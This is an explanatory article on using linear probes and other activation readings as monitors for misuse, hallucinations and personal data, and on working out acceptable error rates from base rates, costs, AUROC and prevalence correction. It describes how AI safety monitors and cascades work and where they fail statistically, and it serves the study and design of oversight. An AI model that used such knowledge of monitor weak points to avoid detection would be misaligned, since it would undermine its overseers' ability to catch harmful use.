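# Reading a language model's internal activations for monitoring and evaluation: what evidence is needed and how much error is tolerable

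## What can be read from inside a language model, and why people read it

A language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next and adding one. In the process it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, that never appear in the text. Over the past decade, researchers have built tools that use activations to infer, for instance, whether a request concerns a weapon or whether a name in an answer is invented. Any such inference about a model's state or behaviour is an internal reading. AI companies now take internal readings on live traffic, and scientists offer them as evidence for claims about what models represent. Readings are sometimes wrong, and how much error is tolerable depends on how people use them.

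### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens: common words stay whole, and rarer ones fall into pieces. It then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe a standard layer as two steps. The attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can take on something from "river" a few words earlier. The second step, a small network known as an MLP, transforms each position's vector on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

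vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

An activation is this running total for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An activation depends only on the text up to and including its own token, so a filter that reads activations can work while the model is still writing its answer.

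*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and produces 2,560 numbers per token at each layer. One token therefore produces 87,040 numbers, and a conversation of a thousand tokens produces about 87 million, which nobody can make sense of just by looking at them.

### The linear probe

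The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to predict the label. A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·x multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. To turn the score into a probability, the probe applies the sigmoid function, σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which gives 0.5 for a score of zero and approaches 1 or 0 for large positive or negative scores.

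Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, and somebody had labelled four requests as dangerous or harmless:

| Activation | Label | Score after one step | Score after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | dangerous | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| (4, 2) | dangerous | 0.00 | 1.58 |
| (1, 2) | harmless | −0.75 | −0.49 |
| (3, 4) | harmless | −1.25 | −0.37 |

Neither number alone separates the dangerous requests from the harmless ones. If we sort the requests by the first number, dangerous and harmless ones alternate. A dangerous request and a harmless one both have 2 as their second number.

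Training starts from w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so every request gets a probability of 0.5. The error on each example is the predicted probability minus the correct one (1 for dangerous, 0 for harmless), which makes it −0.5 for the first two rows and +0.5 for the others. The training rule multiplies each activation by its error, averages over the four examples, and subtracts the result from w. It also subtracts the average error from b. The averaged product is (−0.25, 0.5) and the average error is 0, so the new weights are (0.25, −0.5) and b stays at 0. Three requests now score on the correct side of zero and one scores exactly zero. A second step gives weights of about (0.69, −0.63) and b of about 0.08, and the probe then classifies all four correctly. In effect, it classifies a request as dangerous when the first number is larger than the second. A new request with activation (5, 1) would score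 2.9, a probability of about 95 percent.

A real probe on one layer of Gemma 3 4B works the same way, with 2,560 weights. Such a simple rule can work because models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and w picks out such a direction. This is an empirical finding that Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known exceptions, so the failure of a linear probe does not prove that the information is missing.

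Probes began as a diagnostic tool. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted them to every layer of image classifiers and compared them to thermometers because they take measurements at many places without changing the network. Probes are easy to train because training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In the image model ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99 percent of pictures, while one on the last block misclassified 31 percent. The late layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the input, but they hold it in a form that a linear rule can use. Barez and colleagues list related work on language from 2015 onwards, which tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as sentence length or grammatical category. Later, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025),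 in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes as monitors to pick out conversations in which a model's output could do significant harm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that Google now uses probes to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

### One score for a whole text

A monitor has to reach one decision about a request or an answer, but a probe gives a score for every token. The designer must choose how to combine them, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Take two texts of sixteen tokens and an alarm at any combined score of zero or more:

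| Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Highest average of four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at 2, fifteen at −1 | −0.81 | 2 | −0.25 |
| four in a row at 2, twelve at −1 | −0.25 | 2 | 2 |

If the first text is harmless but has one token with an unusually high score, and the second contains a short dangerous passage, the mean misses the passage because the rest of the text lowers the average. The maximum detects the passage but also flags the harmless text. Only the moving average classifies both texts correctly, and it would miss a dangerous passage of one token.

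Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the filters of the AI company Anthropic, chose a moving average for this reason: without it, one spurious spike could flag an entire exchange. They average over 16 tokens in training. In use they switch to an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into the old average in a fixed proportion:

new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

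Kramár and colleagues use α = 0.5 in their version, so each token counts half as much as the one after it. The system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last sixteen scores.

Designers can also train the probe to weight tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention pooling, in which a second learned vector sets each token's weight and the probe classifies the weighted average of the activations. McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods on conversations unlike the probes' training data. Attention pooling, the plain mean and an average weighted by the scores themselves did best, with small differences between them, while reading only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the maximum did nearly as well as the best methods on medical data, perhaps because a few specific words determine the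 correct label there. The best method therefore depends on whether the evidence is spread through the text or concentrated in one place.

### Features without labels

A probe finds only what somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the list has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries in proportion to their values. In the standard version, training minimises

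squared rebuilding error + λ × sum of the absolute values in the list

where a larger λ forces more entries to zero. Each entry with its direction is a sparse autoencoder feature. Barez and colleagues give four to eight times the length of the activation as the usual size of the list for a model's middle layers, which for Gemma 3 4B would mean between 10,240 and 20,480 features. Some versions fix the number of active ones, commonly at between 32 and 150.

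Features come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and guesses the concept, such as chemistry or flattery. The feature's value can then serve as a score, just like a probe's, though the name remains a guess. A general feature can also stay inactive on a case that a more specific feature has absorbed. Barez and colleagues consider a linear probe the more direct tool when the researcher already has a concept in mind.

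Some tools describe activations in words. One is the natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. These descriptions can include things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe gives a number for a label chosen in advance. They are also harder to score as right or wrong, because a fluent description may be based on a guess about the model's input.

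### Why a probe costs almost nothing

The model already computes its activations to write its answer, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the added work for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, at 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token.

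A separate classifier has to process the text from the beginning. A common approximation is that a language model performs two operations per token for each parameter, a number learned in training. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Gemma 3 4B about 3.9 billion parameters without its image component, so even this small model needs about 8 billion operations per token. That is roughly 20,000 times as many as the probe needs.

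The dimensions in this estimate may be slightly off, but correcting them would make little difference. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 46 layers and a width of 4,608 for the 27-billion-parameter model of the previous generation, Gemma 2. With that width, the probe would need about 424 thousand operations, and even with a tenfold error it would still need about two thousand times less computation. Other estimates differ mostly because they compare the probe with other classifiers. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it reduces computation by a factor of more than 10,000, and McKenzie and colleagues by a factor of up to a million.

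These figures cover only running a finished probe. Someone still has to collect labelled examples and train it, and a customer who sees only the model's text cannot use a probe.

### What follows from a reading

People take internal readings for three purposes, and they differ in what happens next.

When operators read activations to check the quality of answers, they use the result to correct or mark the answer. For example, a probe might give a high score to a date that the model has probably made up. The operator's software can then highlight the date for the reader or run a search to replace it. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary highlight or search, while a miss leaves the reader with an error that would have been there without the probe.

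Filters against dangerous use block a request or escalate it, and the system of Cunningham and colleagues can do both in turn. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier that uses more computation examines the exchange, and the system can refuse only on the basis of the two scores together. An arrangement like this, in which one classifier passes suspicious or uncertain cases to a more computationally intensive one, is called a cascade. A false alarm from the probe wastes some computation, but it denies a user a legitimate answer only if it survives the second stage. McKenzie and colleagues likewise judged their own probes too error-prone to act on users directly but good enough to decide what needs a closer look.

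The third purpose is scientific, and the result is a published claim about the model, such as the one in the title of *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*. No single reading matters much in such work. The danger is that the probe has picked up something that only correlates with the label, such as word frequency, which would make the general claim false. Even a sound probe shows only that activations encode the label, not that the model uses it.

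### Counting the errors

For the first two purposes, four counts give an operator most of the information they need. In an example with 10,000 requests, 100 are target cases, the dangerous requests that the filter should catch. A reading counts as an alarm if its score is at or above the threshold.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
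| All requests | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are target cases: 100 of 10,000, or 1 percent.
- The **detection rate** is the share of target cases that raise an alarm: 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The other 20 are misses.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm: 99 of 9,900, or 1 percent.
- The **flag rate** is the share of all traffic that raises an alarm, rightly or wrongly: 179 of 10,000, or 1.79 percent.

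On live traffic, an operator can directly measure only the flag rate, because nobody has labelled the requests. The detection rate and the false positive rate come from test sets with known labels. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, and the pair of rates at the threshold in use is called the operating point.

Research papers often report the AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen target case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. If two target cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The target case scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe no better than chance gets 0.5.

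A classifier can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold where it is used, because AUROC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that no operator could accept. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the data they used to choose between designs. On their test data, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, it detected 43 percent of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model classifier in the comparison detected 55 percent. The probes did substantially better at false positive rates of 20 to 40 percent. Those rates may be acceptable for a first filter, but they are too high for a system that refuses users' requests.

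## Working out how much error a use can bear

Whether a false positive rate of 1 percent is low enough depends on how rare the target cases are and what happens after an alarm. An operator can work out both effects with simple arithmetic before switching a probe on.

### When most alarms are false

Take one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe with a detection rate of 95 percent:

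| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny fraction of them swamps the true alarms. A better detection rate would hardly help, since perfect detection adds only five true alarms. The general rule is

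true alarms / false alarms = base rate / (1 − base rate) × detection rate / false positive rate

In the first row, the probe is 95 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one, but it still produces 105 false alarms for every true one.

The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its error rates while ignoring how rare its target is. To avoid this, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions before a model carries them out, scores monitors at an assumed base rate of 8 percent. Its targets are that a monitor miss at most 25 percent of the target cases and that at least 70 percent of its alarms be correct. No model in the comparison met both targets. A monitor that just met them would have a false positive rate of about 2.8 percent. On traffic with one harmful exchange in 10,000, only about one in 370 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct,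 so the share of correct alarms reported in a paper means little without the base rate.

*HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check reference lists for invented citations. These models read text, not activations, but their results show how few flags can be right when the target is rare. If 2 percent of citations are invented, 4.0 percent of GPT-5.1's flags are right, which implies that it is only about twice as likely to flag an invented citation as a genuine one. At the same rate, two DeepSeek models each detect at least 89 percent of the invented citations, but fewer than 3 percent of their flags are right. Gemini 2.5 Flash detects fewer invented citations than GPT-5.1, but 9.3 percent of its flags are right because it flags far fewer genuine ones.

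A cascade helps because the first classifier, which needs little compute, raises the base rate for the next one. In the first row of the table, 0.9 percent of the exchanges that reach the second stage are harmful, compared with 0.01 percent of all exchanges. If the second classifier also has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two classifiers' errors are independent. If both wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges, more false alarms remain.

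### The break-even rate

Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, a paper on choosing classifiers when costs and base rates are uncertain, write the expected cost per case as

base rate × (1 − detection rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

A system that never raises an alarm has a detection rate and a false positive rate of zero, so its expected cost is the base rate times the cost of a miss. A probe is worth acting on if it brings the total below that. The gain per catch is the cost of the miss that the alarm prevents, so the two options cost the same at

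break-even false positive rate = (base rate × detection rate × gain per catch) / ((1 − base rate) × cost per false alarm)

Suppose that stopping a harmful exchange is worth $100 to the operator. One possible response to an alarm is a second check that costs 5 cents and, for simplicity, confirms every true alarm. Another is to block the customer, which costs $20 in lost business and complaints if the customer did nothing wrong. For the million exchanges above, the results are:

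| Response | Break-even rate | Net result at 1% | Net result at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second check | 19% | +$9,000 | +$9,475 |
| Blocked customer | 0.0475% | −$190,480 | −$499 |

The same probe at the same threshold produces a large net gain in one row and a large net loss in the other. Even at a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, blocking loses a little money.

The dollar figures are invented, and for real filters the gain per catch is the hardest number to estimate. If stopping one exchange were worth $100,000, the break-even rate for blocking would rise to 47.5 percent. Break-even only compares using the probe with doing nothing, so it doesn't justify blocking almost half of all harmless customers. A higher threshold may be much better than either option.

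To choose the threshold, the operator needs to know what each additional false alarm buys. In Provost and Fawcett's formula, lowering the threshold pays only while

rise in detection rate / rise in false positive rate > ((1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm) / (base rate × cost of a miss)

With the original $100, the right-hand side is about 5 for the second check and about 2,000 for blocking. Blocking more customers would therefore make sense only if an extra 0.01 percentage points of false positives raised detection by at least 20 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for Gemini by minimising a weighted mix of errors, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

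### A robot monitor that cost more than it saved

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates break-even rates for monitors that predict when a robot arm will fail at a task. In its simulations, a neural network controls the arm and each attempt lasts at most 220 steps. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system stops the attempt, resets the scene and starts again. The study assigns each reset a penalty of 1 unit and weights time so that a typical successful attempt has a penalty of 0.1 units.

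With a control network called OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7 percent of attempts failed. One monitor detected 87.9 percent of these failures, but on average only at step 133. Stopping there saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 units. A false alarm cost about 1.24 units, because the robot had to reset and repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. The break-even rate was therefore

(0.137 × 0.879 × 0.09) / (0.863 × 1.24) ≈ 1.01%

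The researchers set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 5 percent. On new attempts the rate was 7.25 percent, and acting on the alarms took 0.08 units more per completed task than ignoring them. With another control network, π0.5, acting on the alarms would have broken even at a false positive rate of 0.45 percent, but the actual rate was 7.04 percent. Even if the detector had recognised every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would have been only 2.0 to 3.3 percent. The 5 percent target was therefore too high from the start, and the researchers could have worked this out from ordinary logs of how often and for how long the robot failed.

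The monitor behind these figures measures the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre, and doesn't use activations. Another monitor in the study, which reads OpenVLA-OFT's internal representations, did worse. With the same 5 percent target, its false positive rate was 26.5 percent and it added about 0.5 units of cost per task. However, it saved money in three of six tests with deliberately weakened robots, which failed more often. The largest saving came where 34 percent of attempts failed, as expected from the base rate in the formula.

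Responding to alarms with a short scripted recovery movement instead of a reset also cut the added cost by a factor of between 3 and 13. On the two main test sets, though, no monitor was reliably better than doing nothing. The prices are assumed and the robots are simulated, so the exact rates won't carry over to a factory. But the monitor with the 7.25 percent rate still caused a loss when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the price of time tenfold.

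### Why a higher AUROC can go with a worse filter

The usual detector scores did not reveal these losses. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five measures of detection and timing, three of them versions of AUROC, favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons. Yet the monitors did not reduce losses compared with doing nothing in any of the 15 combinations.

To see how AUROC can mislead, plot a probe's detection rate against its false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the AUROC. Here are two invented probes, with straight lines between the points:

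| False positive rate | Detection rate, probe A | Detection rate, probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 30% | 60% |
| 10% | 85% | 75% |
| 20% | 97% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **AUROC** | **0.93** | **0.86** |

The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 7.8 percent, and probe B detects more than probe A below that rate. An operator who picks probe A for its higher AUROC and then allows 1 percent false positives will catch 30 of the 100 harmful exchanges, while probe B would catch 60 with the same 9,999 false alarms.

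All of A's lead in AUROC comes from thresholds at which the filter would flag many harmless exchanges. False positive rates from 0 to 1 percent span only a hundredth of the plot's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Provost and Fawcett plot three classifiers whose curves cross in this way, and the best one depends on the limit on false positives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) therefore also reports detection at a false positive rate of 1 percent, which can matter more than AUROC where monitoring is costly.

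Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested an activation probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. When Gao trained a version to do well at false positive rates of up to 10 percent, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the chosen threshold detection rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent and false positives fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. This is good evidence that AUROC and usefulness can move in opposite directions. The evidence for the training method is weak, because Gao had already seen the test results and a similar attempt for a limit of 5 percent cut detection from 71.9 to 57.4 percent. Gao also shows that false alarms add up when one task gives the probe many chances to raise them, and that verifying a strict limit on false positives takes many independent harmless examples.

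### Estimating how common something is

Sometimes nobody acts on individual alarms. A researcher may only want to know what share of conversations has some trait, and the tempting answer is the flag rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that this is a bad estimate and how to correct it. The flag rate mixes true and false alarms:

flag rate = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

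Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same formula for AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. The correction takes one line of arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on the error rates that go into it. For a flag rate of 2 percent:

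| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed detection rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 80% | 0% |
| 1% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% |

If the false positive rate is really 2 percent instead of 1, the estimate of how common the trait is falls to zero. An error of 20 percentage points in the detection rate matters less because it only rescales the estimate, whereas the formula subtracts the false positive rate from the observed flag rate, which is about the same size. If the researcher assumes a false positive rate above 2 percent, the estimate becomes negative, which means that the assumed rates can't have produced the observed flag rate.

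In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), Edwards, Zivich and colleagues use the example of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1 percent of infections and given a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections. About four fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people. If none of them had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7 percent, and if two had, it would have been below zero. Testing a million more women with the same rapid test would reduce the standard error only to about 3.3 points.

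In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise the correction for often giving negative estimates and for treating the test's error rates as certain. The second criticism applies to the short version of the variance formula, but Edwards and colleagues also give Rogan and Gladen's longer version, which includes the uncertainty in both rates. For the probe with 1 percent false positives, the estimate of 1.3 percent would have a margin of roughly 0.8 percentage points either side with 1,000 labelled harmless conversations, and about 0.24 with 10,000. The labelled conversations must also resemble those the researcher wants to measure, because error rates from different traffic may be wrong.

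This becomes harder as the trait gets rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can substantially change the numbers it reports. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, has the same problem, with a base rate near one in a thousand. It applies the correction only within a subset of reports where the apparent share is about a thousand times higher. There, a small error in the false positive rate has little effect on the estimate, but the correction can't recover cases outside the subset.

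When a detector flags nothing, we can still estimate an upper limit on the true share of errors if we know its detection rate for individual cases. With a rate of 20 percent, no flags in 3,000 cases would make a true share above 0.5 percent unlikely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the error patterns in conversations with a transaction agent and raised no alarm on one batch. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about the true share, which is too strong if the detection rate for individual cases is known. But the paper's one-in-five figure can't be used in this calculation because it counts patterns, not individual turns of a conversation.

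Comparisons between two models are riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates from one model for another creates an error that grows as the gap between the judge's detection rate and false positive rate shrinks. On biology questions, that gap was 0.38 for one judge grading Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for the same judge grading Gemma 3. In the paper's biology test, using shared error rates gave the wrong ranking of the two models with high confidence. The same formula applies to probes, so a claim that one model has a trait more often than another needs separate error rates for each model.

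A probe used as a filter can work with a roughly known error rate if each error costs little, but a probe used for measurement needs a precisely known one. If the second check costs 5 cents, the operator has little reason to care whether the false positive rate is 1 percent or 2, because the difference is about $500 against a gain of $9,500. With a flag rate of 2 percent, the same uncertainty leaves the researcher unable to tell whether the trait exists, because a false positive rate of 2 percent would account for every flag. A probe with a false positive rate of 20 percent would be unusable for blocking customers, but a researcher who knew that rate precisely could still use it, because with a detection rate of 80 percent and a flag rate of 20.8 percent, the correction again gives about 1.3 percent.

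## Checking answers for invented facts and personal data

Language models sometimes make up a court case, a date or a journal article and present it as confidently as a real one, which researchers call a hallucination. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that flag invented details while the model is still writing. The Japanese company Rakuten uses a probe to find names, addresses and phone numbers in customers' messages so that it can remove them. In both cases the alarm unit (whatever counts as one alarm) is only a few words long, so an answer with fifty details gives the probe fifty chances to be wrong.

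### Labels from web searches

A made-up citation looks just like a real one, so someone has to look it up before it can be used to train a probe. Obeso and colleagues first collected long answers full of checkable details. They took 2,280 questions from an existing set, LongFact, and built LongFact++, a set about ten times as large, with questions on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases. Each question asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible.

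Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer (people, places, dates, quantities, citations), searched the web for each one and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. They discarded any entity that did not appear word for word in the answer, because the labelling model occasionally invented entities. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training data.

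The method checks entities instead of whole claims because an entity has a clear beginning and end. The probe can score a name as soon as the model has written it, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. However, some false statements contain only real entities, such as a sentence that gives a real senator a role he never played. The labelling model sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method doesn't cover them reliably.

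### Scoring an entity as the model writes it

The linear probe reads one late layer in each of two open Meta models, the 30th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and the 76th of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. It gives each token a probability of being part of a hallucination, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. If only the final digits in "born in 2002" are wrong, an average over the phrase would hide the error.

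Training follows the same logic, gradually shifting the penalty from errors on every token to errors in each entity's highest score. By the end, the penalty is low if the probe gives at least one token of an invented entity a high score and every token of a genuine entity a low score.

A second version, the LoRA probe, adds small trainable components to the layers below the probe. These make hallucinations easier to detect from the activations, but they also change what the model writes. Without a safeguard, the altered 8B model won 35.9 percent of comparisons with the original, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 70.9 to 63.4 percent. Penalising changes to the model's word probabilities raised the win rate to 52.8 percent and the MMLU score to 71.2 percent. With the penalty, the probe's AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.894 without it and 0.854 for the linear probe.

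### Measuring uncertainty by asking ten times

The main alternative is to measure how unsure the model is. Token probabilities are a poor guide, because a model can hesitate between two wordings of a fact it represents well. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how evenly they spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

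where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten attempts at a birth year all give 1948, in whatever wording, the entropy is 0. If five give 1948, three 1949 and two 1951, it is 1.03, and ten different years give 2.30. A model that repeats the same wrong year ten times also gets 0, so the method misses consistent mistakes.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) cut the number of samples by an average of 41 percent, but its method still needs several per question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from one activation, so no sampling is needed when the probe is used. However, even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss mistakes that the model repeats consistently across samples.

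For long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. With Llama 3.3 70B, the methods detected the following shares of errors at a false positive rate of 10 percent:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 26% | 65% | 71% |
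| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 40% | 69% | 65% |

The advantage on long answers is large, and it also appears with the 8B model. Semantic entropy probably does badly on them because a sentence that begins "She worked with" has many true continuations, so disagreement between samples doesn't show that the model is guessing. Asking the model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination worked even worse, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

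The case for the linear probe is weaker on short answers. The entropy of the 8B model's next-token probabilities detected 86 percent of wrong trivia answers, while the linear probe detected 76 percent. Semantic entropy and the linear probe both reached about 57 percent on maths. The trivia test is also easier than ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

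### Highlighting a detail or withholding the answer

Suppose an answer contains 50 details, of which 5 are invented, and the software highlights every detail the probe flags. At the LongFact operating point, the LoRA probe would flag on average 3.6 of the invented details and 4.5 of the genuine ones, so slightly more than half of the highlights would be wrong. A reader who looks up a wrongly highlighted date loses a minute. A miss is worse, because an invented citation without a highlight can look as if somebody had checked it, and the reader finds out only by looking it up anyway. A false positive rate of 10 percent may therefore be tolerable here.

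Obeso and colleagues also tested a more drastic response. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, their software stopped the model as soon as any token scored above 0.5 and replaced the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". Their percentages for Llama 3.3 70B work out as follows for 1,000 questions:

| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
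| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe blocked 454 wrong answers (a detection rate of 83 percent) and 116 correct ones (a false positive rate of 55 percent). Abstaining is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good.

That favourable result depends on the model having got 72 percent of its attempted answers wrong. If only 10 percent were wrong, the same two rates would suppress 492 correct answers per 1,000 attempts to prevent 83 wrong ones. For the suppression to be worthwhile, a wrong answer would have to do about six times as much harm as a correct one does good. Users would also find it hard to notice the lost answers, because they see only "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of about half the correct answers too high for practical use.

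The model can also recheck a flagged claim. In *Features as Rewards*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to maintain, retract or correct each claim that a probe flags. A false alarm then only uses extra computation, unless the model retracts a true claim. They report that the system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model inventing less to begin with, 13 from repaired claims, and 35 from placing the corrections in the answer, where they influenced what the model wrote next.

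To reach the 58 percent reduction, the system must generate 32 versions of each correction and keep the one that other probes score highest. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31 percent without retraining when it was given the same monitor and allowed to insert corrections, so a good part of the benefit comes from simply acting on the alarms.

### Other models and new topics

A probe can check text written by another model if the probe's own model reads that text. When Obeso and colleagues tested this on five models, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. The probe therefore can't depend mainly on internal signs that the writing model was guessing. It may instead detect how implausible a detail is, given what the reading model has learned. *HACK* (2025) provides contrary evidence, since a probe trained on examples from no particular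 model was worse at detecting a given model's own hallucinations.

The type of text a probe is trained on matters more. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Probes trained on long answers trailed by less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. The good results on medical answers are only mild evidence that probes transfer to a new subject, because the training set, LongFact++, also contains medical questions.

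*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested transfer to new subjects more severely, using classifiers that read a small set of individual neurons, in five models and six domains, including law, finance and computer code. Mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563, little better than chance, when the classifier moved to another. This is a serious warning, but it overstates the problem for invented facts, because the study counts any wrong answer as a hallucination and its domains include moral judgements and the sentiment of financial news. A classifier that fails to transfer from trivia to moral questions might still transfer from history to medicine. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that probes for truth transfer between some kinds of truth and fail on others.

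High scores in other studies may come from easier tests. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report a mean AUROC of 0.952 for a simple linear probe. Hallucinated and factual answers differ in their average activation, and detection fell to chance when the researchers removed only that difference. But their examples are controlled pairs of factual and hallucinated answers, and they limit their claims to that setting. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a lead of at least 0.367 AUROC over sampling methods, in tests that include TruthfulQA, which also supplies ready-made answers.

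Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, show how such tests can mislead. A baseline that used only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the benchmark HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A probe with a similar score may have learned the style of invented answers rather than anything about the model's knowledge. They also tested 22 methods on freely generated text. On one set of such text, HaluBench, the two probes trained on labelled activations reached about 0.91, while methods that need no labels were close to chance.

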